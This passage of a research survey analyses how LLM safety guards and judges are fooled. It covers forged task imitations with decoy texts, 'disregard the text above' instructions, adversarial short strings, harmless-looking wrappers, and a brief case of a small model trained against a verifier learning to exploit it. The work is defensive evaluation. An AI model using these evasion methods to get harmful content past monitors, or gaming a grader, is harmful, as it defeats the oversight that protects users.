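Despite the zeros in the table, the evidence against persuasion is narrow, because every row with an instruction uses the same sentence, which tells the guard to disregard the text above. If Shieldstral had obeyed it, the guard would have had nothing left to judge and might not have answered "no". When Kanwat added this sentence to the full imitation, the bypass rate fell from 100% to 92%. He also argues that a guard open to persuasion should have done worse, but a rate of 100% can't rise. The comparison shows that the attack didn't need the instruction, but not whether an instruction would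 have strengthened a weaker attack.

A separate test tried claims about the verdict, such as a note of approval or a supposed earlier result from the guard. Shieldstral cleared between 6% and 19% of 200 harmful items it had flagged, depending on which of four such claims was used, compared with 96% for the imitation question and document. Persuasion therefore worked on some items, but far less often than rebinding.

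### Varying the harm in the decoy

In the most direct test of the hypothesis, Kanwat kept the form of the attack fixed and changed only the decoy. He first scored three decoys on their own, then used them in attacks on 39 flagged requests. A decoy that scored 0.00 cleared every request, and one that scored close to 1 cleared none, as rebinding predicts.

The third decoy scored only 0.03 on its own, well below the cut-off, so a guard that judged only the decoy would have cleared every request. The guard cleared 33% of them, and the median score under attack was 0.71, so the original request evidently still affected the verdict. Kanwat had chosen this decoy in advance as his "harmful" one, before discovering how low it scored. His planned test was therefore invalid, and he added the comparison of three decoys later.

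He repeated the test on a larger scale with 40 decoys and 150 requests. Decoys that scored below 0.1 on their own got 98% of requests past the guard, and those that scored above 0.9 got none past it. The Spearman rank correlation between a decoy's own score and its bypass rate was −0.84, where −1 would mean the bypass rate always fell as the score rose and 0 would mean the two rankings were unrelated.

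Kanwat had predicted a correlation of −0.8 or stronger and a bypass rate that never rose from one range of scores to the next. The correlation met his threshold, but its 95% interval runs from −0.93 to −0.67, and the correlation on his development data was −0.78. The bypass rate did not fall steadily through the middle of the scale. The results at both ends of the scale strongly support rebinding. In the middle, Shieldstral seems to combine information from both texts.

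Other controls show which part of the task the attacker can replace. Kanwat changed the imitation question to an off-topic one, such as whether the text is a poem or a weather forecast, and repeated the harmful request in the imitation document. A guard that simply answered the last question in its input would correctly answer "no" and so let the request through. Yet five variants of this attack got at most 9% of 45 requests through. An unrelated question followed by a harmless decoy also got only 9% through.

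So Shieldstral answers the imitation question only if it looks like a safety question, rather than carrying out whatever task comes last. The attacker gains by replacing the text being judged, not the standard used to judge it. This is a little surprising, because *Shieldstral* describes training on millions of examples in which the answer for a harmful text changes to "no" when the question is about a different harm.

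Kanwat also used activation patching, which copies some of a model's internal activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes. Each pair of inputs consisted of an attacked text and the same text with the request and the decoy swapped. In a model with 26 layers, copying the activations at the final position flipped at least 99% of verdicts from layer 20 onwards. This shows only that the verdict is already present in the activations at the position where the model outputs it.

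Copying activations between runs at the imitation labels, alone or together with those at the imitation question, flipped at most 3% of verdicts. But these positions hold the same words in both runs, and Kanwat did not copy activations at the request or the decoy, where a switch of target would be easier to detect. He treats the experiment as uninformative. The evidence for rebinding therefore comes from how the verdict changes with the input, and no one has yet identified the computation inside Shieldstral that selects which text to judge.

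### The attack on five guards

Kanwat then built a benchmark, GuardRebind, to test whether other guards fail in the same way. It covers five guards. The main test set has 600 harmful and 600 benign texts for each guard except gpt-oss-safeguard, which Kanwat used through a paid service and tested on 200 harmful and 200 benign texts.

The benchmark includes 52 attack families, which differ in features such as label style and the number of imitation tasks. One kind of forgery imitates the guard's whole task in that guard's own format. Kanwat finalized this forgery before any run on the test data, although he had revised the Qwen3Guard version after trying it on training data.

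The percentages below are bypass rates, and the last column counts the families with a rate above 50%.

| Guard | Best of 52 families | Own-format imitation | Instruction only | Best with a harmful decoy | Families above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 99.2% | 71.7% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 36 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 11.1% | 44 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 100% | 73.6% | 20.2% | 84.3% | 25 |
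| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 93.4% | 81.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 100% | 71.7% | 6.2% | 9.4% | 16 |

Every guard had at least one attack family that cleared more than 93% of its flagged items. Kanwat picked that family for each guard after seeing the results, and the highest of 52 measurements tends to overstate how well the same attack would work on new texts. His confidence intervals don't adjust for this. Picking the best attack afterward is more realistic if the attacker has a copy of the guard and can also try many attacks. The own-format imitation is the fairer way to compare guards, and it cleared between 71.7% and 100% of flagged items.

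Shieldstral's 71.7% is well below the 100% of the first experiment, though the attack has the same form. The benchmark takes its requests from six sources and draws the decoys from a pool. Its looser rule for what counts as flagged probably didn't cause the drop, since a request that scores 0.6 should be easier to clear than one that scores 0.95.

Adding the imitation question also made less difference in the benchmark than on the 75 AdvBench requests. In the benchmark, an imitation document alone got 25–37% of the previously flagged items past Shieldstral, compared with 70–72% when the document came with a matching question. On the AdvBench requests, adding the question had raised the bypass rate from 9% to 100%.

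Kanwat predicted that instructions alone would clear no more than 10% on every guard, but the rate on ShieldGemma was higher. The low rates on the other four guards fit his account, but they don't show that a guard will resist every kind of persuasion. In the test by Li and colleagues, for example, Llama Guard 3 let through most flagged phishing emails that falsely claimed to be training examples.

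### What each guard still catches

These bypass rates don't account for how many harmful items each guard flagged before the attack, and Qwen3Guard flagged far more than ShieldGemma. Multiplying that number by the share still flagged under attack gives roughly how many each guard still catches.

| Guard | Harmful items tested | Caught without an attack | Caught under own-format imitation | Caught under best attack |
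|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 600 | 300 | 85 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 600 | 374 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 600 | 168 | 44 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 600 | 536 | 98 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 200 | 113 | 32 | 0 |

(The counts assume that the added text doesn't cause a guard to flag items that it had missed before.)

Under the most effective attack against it, Qwen3Guard catches about 35 of the 600 harmful items, or 6%, down from 89%. ShieldGemma's detection rate falls from 28% to zero. The attack on Qwen3Guard lets through about 501 more harmful items than before, while the attack on ShieldGemma lets through only 168 more, because ShieldGemma already missed 432. An operator who compared only the bypass rates would rank Qwen3Guard slightly ahead and miss how much its protection depends on the attacker not knowing the attack.

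Qwen3Guard is also harder to attack. Imitations with generic labels cleared at most 18.3% of its flagged items, and only eight of the 52 families cleared more than half. In a trial on 40 training items, imitating only the conversation cleared five, while imitating the entire task cleared all 40. The full imitation's length does not explain its success, since harmless filler of the same length cleared only 4.7% in the benchmark. The full imitation with a harmful decoy stayed flagged, with a median score of 0.997. These results fit the idea that each guard's format determines how much text makes a complete task.

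Kanwat mostly tested small models and did not compare sizes within a family, so the larger versions of ShieldGemma (9 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen3Guard (4 and 8 billion) may resist better. But size isn't reliable protection. In an earlier check on Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, an imitation of the guard's own format cleared all 29 flagged requests, while a plain claim that the content was safe cleared none. Kanwat doesn't count this result as evidence of rebinding because the imitation might have worked by disrupting the hosting company's chat template.

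### Where rebinding fits badly

For ShieldGemma, it made almost no difference whether the decoy was harmful. When the attack imitated all three parts (instruction, question and document), ShieldGemma cleared 84.3% of flagged items with a harmful decoy and 83.3% with a harmless one. If it had been grading the decoy, it should have flagged the harmful one. It seems more likely that the unusual formatting helped the attack evade detection. Persuasion may also contribute, because the imitation instruction is to disregard the earlier text, and ShieldGemma was the guard most affected by instructions alone.

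*ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's paper on the guard, describes a prompt layout that may explain the difference. When the guard screens a user's message, the prompt gives the message first, then the safety principle, and then asks whether the message violates it. The developer's real policy and question therefore always follow any imitation in the message, however complete. If guards grade the last complete task, this order should protect ShieldGemma against rebinding, which is consistent with the decoy's lack of effect on it. The protection would be limited, since the forgeries still worked. Training a version of Shieldstral with the document before the question would be a good test of this explanation.

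On Llama Guard 3 the decoy's content did matter, and harmful decoys cleared at most 11.1%. But harmless text with no labels cleared 41.2% when Kanwat added it after the request, so much of the failure comes from the trailing text itself. The harmful-decoy test can't separate the two causes, because a guard that gives most weight to the end of its input would also flag harmful text there. Rebinding may account for some of the remaining difference of up to 59 points between plain trailing text and the best forgery. But on this guard too, an imitation document without a question cleared 53–69%, so a complete task was often unnecessary.

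Another explanation is the wording of the real prompt, which tells Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard to assess only the last user message. If an attacker adds text that looks like another user message, a guard that judges that text is arguably following its developer's instruction. Kanwat therefore describes the weakness in these two guards as partly a gap in the task specification. A developer could in principle close the gap by stating which messages are genuine, but the guard would still need a reliable way to find where each one ends.

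### Why a role boundary did not protect gpt-oss-safeguard

gpt-oss-safeguard has the role boundary that Shieldstral lacks, with the policy in the system message and the content in the user message. OpenAI taught it the instruction hierarchy by training it on examples in which messages with different roles conflict. If the main danger were that the content might overrule the policy, this would be the natural remedy.

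Kanwat first tried the attack on 30 AdvBench requests that the guard had flagged. The guard labeled all 30 safe when the attack imitated its own format, but none when the attack simply claimed that the content was safe. Kanwat then removed all commands from the imitation and varied the decoy. The guard labeled 93% safe with a harmless decoy and 0% with a harmful one.

The result with the harmful decoy shows that the role boundary partly worked, since the guard applied the policy correctly to the decoy. The attacker had not replaced the policy or told the model to disobey it, so there was no conflict between system and user for the hierarchy to resolve. Rebinding exploits the fact that OpenAI's training covers whose instructions to follow but not which part of a user message is the text to be judged.

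In the benchmark, the imitation of the guard's own format cleared 71.7% of the 113 flagged items, again without an instruction, while generic imitations cleared only 2–13%. As with Qwen3Guard, the forgery had to look like the guard's own format, even though the real format uses reserved tokens that the attacker couldn't produce in this test. The 100% in the table of five guards comes from a forgery that also told the guard to disregard earlier text, so that result could reflect rebinding, persuasion or both.

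When the content contained several imitation tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes returned a separate verdict for each block of text. This is direct evidence that the model can grade parts of a single user message as separate items. Kanwat counted the whole message as flagged if any verdict was unsafe, and under that rule two of the attack families succeeded only about 3% of the time. If only the last verdict had counted, the same replies would have given success rates of 87–91%. Whether the attack succeeds can therefore depend on the developer's parsing code, and it is safest to treat a reply with more than one verdict as a failure.

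Persuasion also worked in some cases here. A direct command to output the label for "safe" got 20% of the 30 requests labelled safe, with a 95% interval from 10% to 37%. The rate was 6.2% for the benchmark's instructions, which said to disregard earlier text but did not name a verdict. The two tests used different requests, and the interval is wide, but the difference is a reason not to generalise from one wording to all instructions.

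### Whether grading a forged task is still instruction-following

These experiments count against the simplest version of the inheritance argument, in which chat training leaves a guard inclined to obey commands in the text. The most effective attack on Shieldstral contains no command, and commands without an imitation task rarely worked. Chat training could still be indirectly responsible, because chat models also learn to recognise a question followed by a text as a task to carry out.

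In Kanwat's results, guards that started as chat models were not consistently easier to rebind, although they should have been if that were the main cause. The own-format imitation cleared all flagged items on Llama Guard 3 1B, which Meta built from a pretrained model. Its bypass rate was 71.7% on Shieldstral, which also started from a base checkpoint, compared with 73.6% on ShieldGemma and 81.7% on Qwen3Guard, which started from instruction-tuned checkpoints. Instructions alone also showed no consistent difference between the two groups. They cleared 2.9% and 7.0% on the two guards that started as pretrained models, and 20.2% and 0.7% on the two that started as chat models.

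This comparison can't rule out a contribution from chat training, since the guards also differ in size, data and prompt format, and not all of their failures are cases of rebinding. But it makes it hard to argue that a guard must begin as a chat model to be vulnerable. Llama Guard 3 is an awkward example because so much of its failure comes from trailing text. Shieldstral is a better one, although its developers blended in a share of the instruction-tuned Ministral. They say this passed on some general instruction-following, but they measured only its effect on accuracy. Attacking the version from before the blending would show whether the blending affects the guard's vulnerability.

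Guard training is a likelier source. According to *Shieldstral*, the developers varied the wording of the training instructions and questions so that the guard could handle policies written in different ways. The same flexibility would make the guard more likely to accept a forged question as real, which could explain why a paraphrase or a generic safety question was enough. The training categories include jailbreaks and prompt injection, so the data presumably contains hostile documents. But *Shieldstral* doesn't mention training on documents that contain a second grading task, and without such examples the guard would have had no particular training to follow the developer's task rather than the attacker's.

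Qwen3Guard's resistance to generic forgeries fits this explanation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a long prompt with fixed components, including the task, policy, categories, conversation and output format. Training on over a million examples in such a format could teach a model to recognise only the full layout as a task. But a fixed layout can't be the whole reason, because Llama Guard 3 also has one, and forgeries in every label style Kanwat tried worked against it.

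The amount of guard training might also explain the difference in persuasion between the two guards that began as chat models. ShieldGemma's developers trained it on 10,500 annotated examples, about a hundredth of Qwen3Guard's data, plus variants of some of them. If guard training gradually teaches a chat model not to act on the text it reads, ShieldGemma would have had less chance to learn this. This is only a plausible guess, because there are just two guards to compare and added text of any kind easily disrupts ShieldGemma.

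Part of the cause could predate both chat training and guard training. A base checkpoint predicts how a text is likely to continue. If a page contains two exercises of the same kind and then space for one answer, the answer to the second exercise is a natural continuation. A model could therefore learn from ordinary documents to answer the last task, without ever learning to follow instructions. This would be hard to check on the untrained Ministral, which never predicted a violation and so gave no correct "unsafe" verdicts for an attack to change.

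Whether instruction tuning causes rebinding thus depends partly on how broadly the term "instruction tuning" is used. Guard training is itself a narrow form of instruction tuning, since the model learns to answer a question about a text, and it may well produce the weakness. The claim that guards inherit the weakness from chat training has much less support. Kanwat also removed most of Shieldstral's weakness to appended forgeries by training the finished guard further, though not against an attacker who could see its scores. This improvement is what one would expect if the original guard training had never taught the model which text to judge.

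## Why a small change in the text can flip the verdict

Kanwat's attack turned Shieldstral's confident "unsafe" verdicts into confident "safe" ones without changing a word of the harmful requests. This is possible because the verdict depends on one number, which the guard computes in a single step from its internal state. Head-based classifiers do the same, so replacing a generated verdict with a classification head doesn't by itself remove the weakness.

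### From hidden state to verdict

At each position in a prompt, each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Let h be the final layer's hidden state at the last position before the verdict. In Llama-3.2-3B, h has 3,072 entries. The output layer stores a vector of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. To compute a token's logit, the model takes the dot product of that token's vector and h, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

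Suppose a guard's two labels are single tokens with vectors w_unsafe and w_safe. Putting their two logits into the scoring formula given earlier for Shieldstral yields

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), where g = (w_unsafe − w_safe)·h.

This is the logistic function of g, and g is the logit gap.

A generated verdict limited to two label words is mathematically a two-class linear classifier. A two-class head combines its own two vectors with h in the same way, so its score has the same form. Heads usually add a constant to g, which has the same effect as moving the threshold.

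In an invented example, h has only three entries, (1.5, 0.5, 1), and the difference between the label vectors is (2, −1, 0.5). The gap is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, so the score is 0.95 and the guard flags the text. The attacker then adds a sentence that changes h by (−1.5, 0.5, 0). The gap falls by 3.5 to −0.5 and the score falls to 0.38, so the text passes at a threshold of 0.5. Another sentence might change h by (1, 2, 0), which is a larger change overall, yet leave the gap at 3 because its effects cancel out. The attacker can therefore flip the verdict by moving h in a direction that lowers the gap, without erasing what the model has recognised in the text.

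A lower threshold gives some protection. A threshold of t corresponds to a gap of ln(t/(1 − t)), so lowering t from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the cutoff from 0 to about −2.2, which would catch the text in the example. But Kanwat's attack moved Shieldstral's median gap by about −8.4, nearly four times as far.

With three labels, a guard can flag a text even when its most likely label is "safe". For Qwen3Guard, Kanwat added the probabilities of "unsafe" and "controversial" to get the score. If those labels each had a logit of 1 and "safe" had 1.5, "safe" would be the most likely label, but the score would be 0.55 and the text would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5. With two labels, the most likely label and the score always agree at that threshold.

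Neural classifiers commonly end in a linear layer, including many that are hard to fool, so the linear step alone does not explain the weakness. The step is linear in h, but h depends on the text through many non-linear layers, and a few added words can move h a long way. How easily an attacker can meet the formula's condition for a flip depends on the rest of the model.

### What still differs between the designs

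A classification head's label vectors are learned only from labelled examples. A generative guard starts with vectors for "safe" and "unsafe" from pretraining, where the model learned to predict those words in texts about bank vaults and car seats as well as moderation. Text that makes "safe" a natural next word might therefore raise that word's logit even when the content breaks the policy. Guard training should weaken this effect but may not remove it.

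Guards can also differ in the body of the model, which computes h. Prompt Guard 2 uses an encoder and most generative guards use a chat or text-prediction model, but a developer can put a head on a chat model too. A comparison between a head and a generated verdict is fair only if both use the same body with the same training, which matters for the measured comparisons in the next section.

The remaining difference is the prompt. Prompt Guard 2 has no written instructions for an attacker to imitate, but if a classification head were added to a model that still takes a written policy as input, an attacker could imitate that policy.

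### Short strings that flip general-purpose judges

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) looked for short strings that push the logit gap across zero. They first released the work in December 2025, and the figures here come from the revised version accepted for NeurIPS 2026. They targeted general chat models acting as judges of whether an answer is correct, rather than guards. Each judge received a question, a response and a reference answer, and replied "yes" or "no". In all 2,200 cases they checked, the first generated token settled the decision, so the formula above describes these judges well.

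In that study, a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge approves. The corresponding error for a guard is clearing a harmful text, which earlier sections called a false negative.

The strings were one to seven tokens long and looked fairly natural. Their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, was between about 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for strings from an older, gradient-based method. Some were fragments of chat templates, but others were ordinary words. One everyday word followed by a comma, submitted as the entire answer, got Qwen3-30B to approve between 50% and 87% of the wrong responses on each of the four datasets.

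The new search produced false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of six judges and four datasets. The two exceptions were 69.3% for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 79.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on a multi-subject dataset. Ten strings that earlier researchers had picked by hand averaged 54–72% on three of the datasets and 96.5% on GSM8K, which left the new search little room for improvement there.

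These rates need careful reading because a question counts as a success if any string in a large pool flips the verdict. For Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH dataset, the best single string flipped the verdict on 32.7% of the questions, the best ten together on 61.5%, and the full pool of 936 strings on 99.85%. The median rate for a single string across the study was 30.3%.

Second, the string replaced the whole answer. Li, Wu and Liu also ran a more realistic test, with the string after a wrong answer, and the rates were much lower. The table shows each judge's average over the four datasets. Those in the first column are calculated from the published figures. Omni-Judge is a mathematics judge based on Llama 3, and the other five are general-purpose models.

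| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |

Even in the second column, an attack counts as a success if any of several hundred strings works. Without a string, the judges approved at most 2% of the wrong answers on any dataset.

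The researchers then removed every string that contained a template marker, a role name, a verdict word or a phrase announcing an answer. In the replacement setting, the rate on Qwen3-30B barely changed, from 98.3% to 94.5%, but on Omni-Judge it fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Omni-Judge started lower because both tests used strings found on other model families. Two judges with the same kind of yes-or-no output can therefore fail for different reasons. Ordinary text is enough to mislead Qwen3-30B, while Omni-Judge reacts mostly to text that resembles parts of a prompt or an answer.

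In three models, successful strings moved h, on average, away from the "no" side. This was inevitable because the analysis included only strings that flipped the verdict. However, little of the movement was along the direction that decides the verdict. The cosine similarity between the average change and that direction was between −0.08 and −0.18, where −1 would mean exactly opposite and 0 perpendicular. Squaring these numbers shows that only about 1–3% of the average change, measured by squared length, lay along the deciding direction. The strings altered the model's state in many ways, and this small component was enough to flip the verdict.

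### What carries over to guards

The replacement figures do not apply to guards, because an attacker who replaces a harmful request with an innocuous word has nothing harmful left to send, and the guard is right to clear the word. Only the setting where the string follows the original text resembles an attack on a guard. The original text in that setting was a one-line wrong answer, though, and a few added tokens might have less influence next to a long, plainly harmful request.

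The task also differs. Three of the four datasets, which account for 18 of the 24 combinations, consist of mathematics problems. A judge has to compare an answer with a reference, and an empty or one-word answer gives it little to compare, whereas a guard can often recognise a harmful request from its content alone. Li, Wu and Liu explicitly exclude harmful content and attempts to bypass safety filters from their study.

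Two of the three researchers work at Palo Alto Networks, whose security research team, Unit 42, describes the work less carefully in a post titled *Auditing the Gatekeepers*. The post reports a 99% success rate in bypassing controls. It also describes an attacker who adds a short string to prohibited content so that a judge will approve it, but it gives no results for that scenario, and the paper's tests can't substitute for them.

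The mechanism does carry over, because a guard that answers with one of two words has the same final step as these judges and is often built on a model from the same families. Short, natural text can therefore probably shift a guard's gap too, but only tests on guards can show how often this flips a verdict. Kanwat's control with harmless, unlabelled text is the nearest such test so far. It cleared far more items on Llama Guard 3 than on Shieldstral, so guards evidently vary too. He did not search for the most effective wording in that control, but an attacker who can see the scores could try hundreds of strings, as Li, Wu and Liu did.

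A model's training seems to affect its vulnerability more than the form of its output does. Strings found using a small Llama model that answers yes or no also raised the scores that a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave to bad responses on a scale from 1 to 5. With the best strings of each length, an average of 80.9% of these responses scored 4 or more, compared with 37.7% without a string. But a version of Qwen2.5-7B that also answers yes or no, and was trained specifically to check answers, approved no wrong answers when a string followed them. The researchers did not search for strings on that model directly, so it is probably less robust than this result suggests.

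### Wrapping harmful text in harmless text

Tests on safety judges are more relevant to guards. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 pairs of a harmful request and a model's response from the HarmBench benchmark, each labeled by three people. The judges had to decide whether each response complied with the request. One was HarmBench's own classifier, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned for this task. The others were small chat models prompted to act as judges.

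All four judges answer yes or no, and Gao computed their scores from the logits of those two words. Because this final step is the same for each judge, any difference in robustness must come from the models, their training or their prompts.

Gao took the harmful responses that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them, leaving the responses unchanged. The wrappers were a refusal sentence at the start, pleasantries before and after, a claim that the text was educational, and a claim that it came from a novel. The flip rate, or the judge's bypass rate, is the share of these responses that the judge then cleared.

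| Judge | Harmful responses flagged without a wrapper | Flipped by pleasantries | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by at least one wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% (175) | 18.3% | 38.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% (47) | 46.8% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% (16) | 68.8% | 87.5% | 100% |

(The numbers in brackets are counts of responses.)

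The pleasantries serve as a neutral-filler control because they don't mention harm or permission. On the three chat models, they still flipped about half to four fifths as many verdicts as the refusal sentence did, so much of the weakness is plain evasion.

A wrapper could leave the harmful words in place and still change the meaning of the whole response, so Gao had two people check a random sample of 80 responses whose verdicts had flipped. They agreed on 75, and after further review of the other five, all 80 counted as still harmful. In two of the five disputed cases, the refusal sentence had misled one of the annotators too.

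The gap between the classifier and the chat models is large, but part of it may reflect how close each judge's scores were to the threshold. Qwen2.5-3B flagged only 16 harmful responses. If their scores were barely over the threshold, even a slight shift would have reversed the verdicts. The HarmBench classifier flags responses readily, and its scores may have started well above the threshold. Gao doesn't report these margins. He also didn't tune the prompts for the chat models, and better instructions might have made them both more accurate and more robust.

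The classifier was not robust to a stronger attacker. When Gao used the classifier's weights to optimise a 20-token ending for each response, 21 of 30 confidently flagged responses got through (70%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 86%). The other nine still scored at least 0.93 after a short search. Fine-tuning had made the classifier insensitive to ordinary wrappers, but text could still push h in some directions that changed the verdict.

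### Scores near the cut-off

The classifier's 97.4% detection rate also depends on the test dataset, which HarmBench's developers built to validate the classifier. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight evaluators on 1,040 responses to attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3. People labelled 48 of these responses as successful attacks, and the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of them. Llama Guard 3 missed three but counted as successful 20 responses that people had not.

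Changing the cut-off can alter the result even when the text stays the same. One judge in that comparison rated responses from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, but 1.3% when only scores of 5 did. Another judge used a scale from 0 to 10, and its result stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% across cut-offs because its scores clustered at the two ends. A wrapper that shifts every score slightly should likewise flip many verdicts for a judge with middling scores and few for a judge with extreme ones.

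### Wrappers on deployed guards

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (*Style Over Substance*, 2026) ran a similar test that included two dedicated guards, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They used 600 replies from the JailbreakBench benchmark, half of them harmful and half refusals, and measured how often each judge changed its verdict when given the same input again. They call this rate the noise floor, and a flip rate below it is weak evidence that a change in the text affected the verdict.

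The table shows how often wrappers turned a correct "unsafe" into "safe". GPT-4o-mini appears twice because the researchers tested it with two grading prompts.

| Wrapper around a harmful reply | GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 2.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Ethical reflection | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
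| Imitation of careful reasoning | 2.4% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Moralising ending | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claim of an authorised course | 1.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Token refusal, then a hypothetical frame | 19.9% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 0.3% |

These rates are far below Gao's. For example, the token refusal moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by only 0.4%, while a refusal sentence flipped 39–88% of verdicts on Gao's chat models. His models were smaller and his prompt did not warn them about such tricks, so a flip rate of 57–100% is not typical of chat models acting as judges. Zhou and colleagues' chat models were not frontier systems either.

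The two GPT-4o-mini columns show how much the prompt alone can matter. With the same model and output layer, the flip rate for the token refusal fell from 19.9% under the general prompt to 1.7% under the content-only prompt. The general prompt already included an instruction to assess content rather than tone and a warning about refusals followed by harmful detail. The content-only prompt was shorter and included an explicit instruction to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing. The comparison can't separate the effect of the length from that of the wording.

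On Llama Guard 4, the most effective wrapper was the claim of an authorised cybersecurity course. The pattern of flips fits evasion, in which the added sentence blends into the text around it, better than persuasion, in which the guard treats the claim as a justification. If persuasion were the cause, malware replies should have flipped most often, but none of the malware and hacking replies flipped. Flips were most common for privacy (35%) and disinformation (33%), where harmful content is ordinary prose, though some categories contain few replies.

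Wrappers that sound responsible sometimes made verdicts stricter. On Llama Guard 4, the moralising ending changed the verdict on 16 harmful replies from "safe" to "unsafe" and changed none from "unsafe" to "safe". One would expect this if added text shifts h in a direction that depends on the guard and the wording, rather than simply towards "safe" because the tone is reassuring.

Repeating the test would not have removed the problem. Under the course wrapper, 11.9% of the replies flipped on Llama Guard 4 in all three repeats. GPT-4o-mini was less consistent, and with the token refusal, the share of replies on which its verdict varied between runs rose from 0.5% to 10.0%. The wrapper may have left many scores so close to the threshold that tiny variations between runs changed the verdict.

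Two annotators, one of them an author, checked 44 sampled flips on harmful replies and found that all were errors by the judge. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the length or position of the wrappers or test neutral filler, so their results can't show how much of the effect comes from the meaning of the added text.

### When the guard reasons first

The formula changes when a guard writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The last hidden state then depends on the input x and on the reasoning r that the model has just generated. The overall probability of "unsafe" is an average over all the reasoning the model might produce:

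p(unsafe | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · σ(g(x, r)),

where σ is the logistic function and g(x, r) is the gap after that reasoning.

Suppose 70% of the possible lines of reasoning lead to the conclusion that a text is harmful and a score of 0.99, while the other 30% lead to the conclusion that it is harmless and a score of 0.02. The average score is about 0.70, but no single run produces a score near that. The verdict is nearly fixed once the reasoning reaches a conclusion, so an attacker gains little by nudging the gap between the final label scores and has to influence the reasoning instead. A developer who reads only the final label probabilities will see high confidence in either kind of run.

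The results for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reasons at length, are consistent with this explanation. None of the nine wrappers that Zhou and colleagues tested changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, below its noise floor of 1.5%. However, reasoning did not protect the guard against Kanwat's forged tasks, because a guard that mistakes the decoy for the text it should judge can still reason correctly and return the right verdict for the decoy.

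General-verifier, one of the judges in *AdvJudge-Zero*, shows a similar contrast on mathematics. It writes an explanation before its verdict, and the pool of short strings got it to approve fewer than 4% of wrong answers on every dataset. Forged fields from its own prompt raised the rate to 32% on MATH, but only to 1% on GSM8K. In another experiment, Li, Wu and Liu used its verdicts as the reward for training a small model, which learned to exploit it in all five runs. When a solution broke off before giving an answer, general-verifier supplied one in its explanation and approved the solution.

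Neither example isolates the effect of reasoning, because the judges that reasoned also differed from the others in training and prompt. Running one guard on the same attacks with and without reasoning would be a cleaner test.

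## Classification heads and generated verdicts under the same attacks

Comparisons between finished guards rarely test a classification head and a generated verdict on the same underlying model with the same training, because three variables tend to change together. The first is the readout, which is whether the verdict comes from a head or from a label word. The second is the architecture, which is either an encoder or a decoder, a model that reads from left to right and can generate text. The third is the checkpoint that guard training started from, which is either a base model or an instruction-tuned one.

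NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and Prompt Guard 2, for example, differ in all three, and in task, size and training data as well.

### One set of attacks for eight systems

Li and colleagues sent the same attacks to Jev, Llama Guard 3 8B, Prompt Guard 2 and five general-purpose models prompted as judges (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM). They used 100 cases per condition in most tests.

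TypeSafe AI, the company behind Jev, publishes five recommended questions for moderation. Four are yes-or-no questions about jailbreaks, harmful requests, medical advice and self-harm, and the fifth rates severity from 0 to 3. A fixed rule turns the answers into an action. For jailbreaks and harmful requests, a probability of 0.70 or more blocks the message, and a probability from 0.35 up to 0.70 sends it to human review. A severity of 2 or more turns a review into a block.

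The general-purpose judges received the same questions in a written prompt. The researchers accessed them through a service that doesn't return token probabilities, so each judge had to write its probabilities in its answer. These written probabilities are a different readout from a classification head's output or the logit of a label word.

The table shows what each system flagged without an attack. A dash means that it did not take part in that test.

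| System | Harmful requests | Benign requests | Instructions hidden in tool results | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 97% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 97% | 61% |
| GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 | 81–89% | 9–12% | 98% | 77–81% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | – | – | 30% | 52% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | – | – | 64% | – |

The moderation attacks excluded both dedicated classifiers because neither can answer Jev's set of questions. The moderation results therefore compare Jev only with prompted chat models.

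### Why one sentence got past GPT-6 Astra but rarely past Jev

The designs differed little under direct commands and self-justifications, which got at most 6% of flagged requests past any judge on moderation. The highest rate was 1% for Jev and 6% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of GPT-6 Astra's 6% may be noise, because it changed its decision on 7.5% of inputs when given them again, compared with 1% for Jev.

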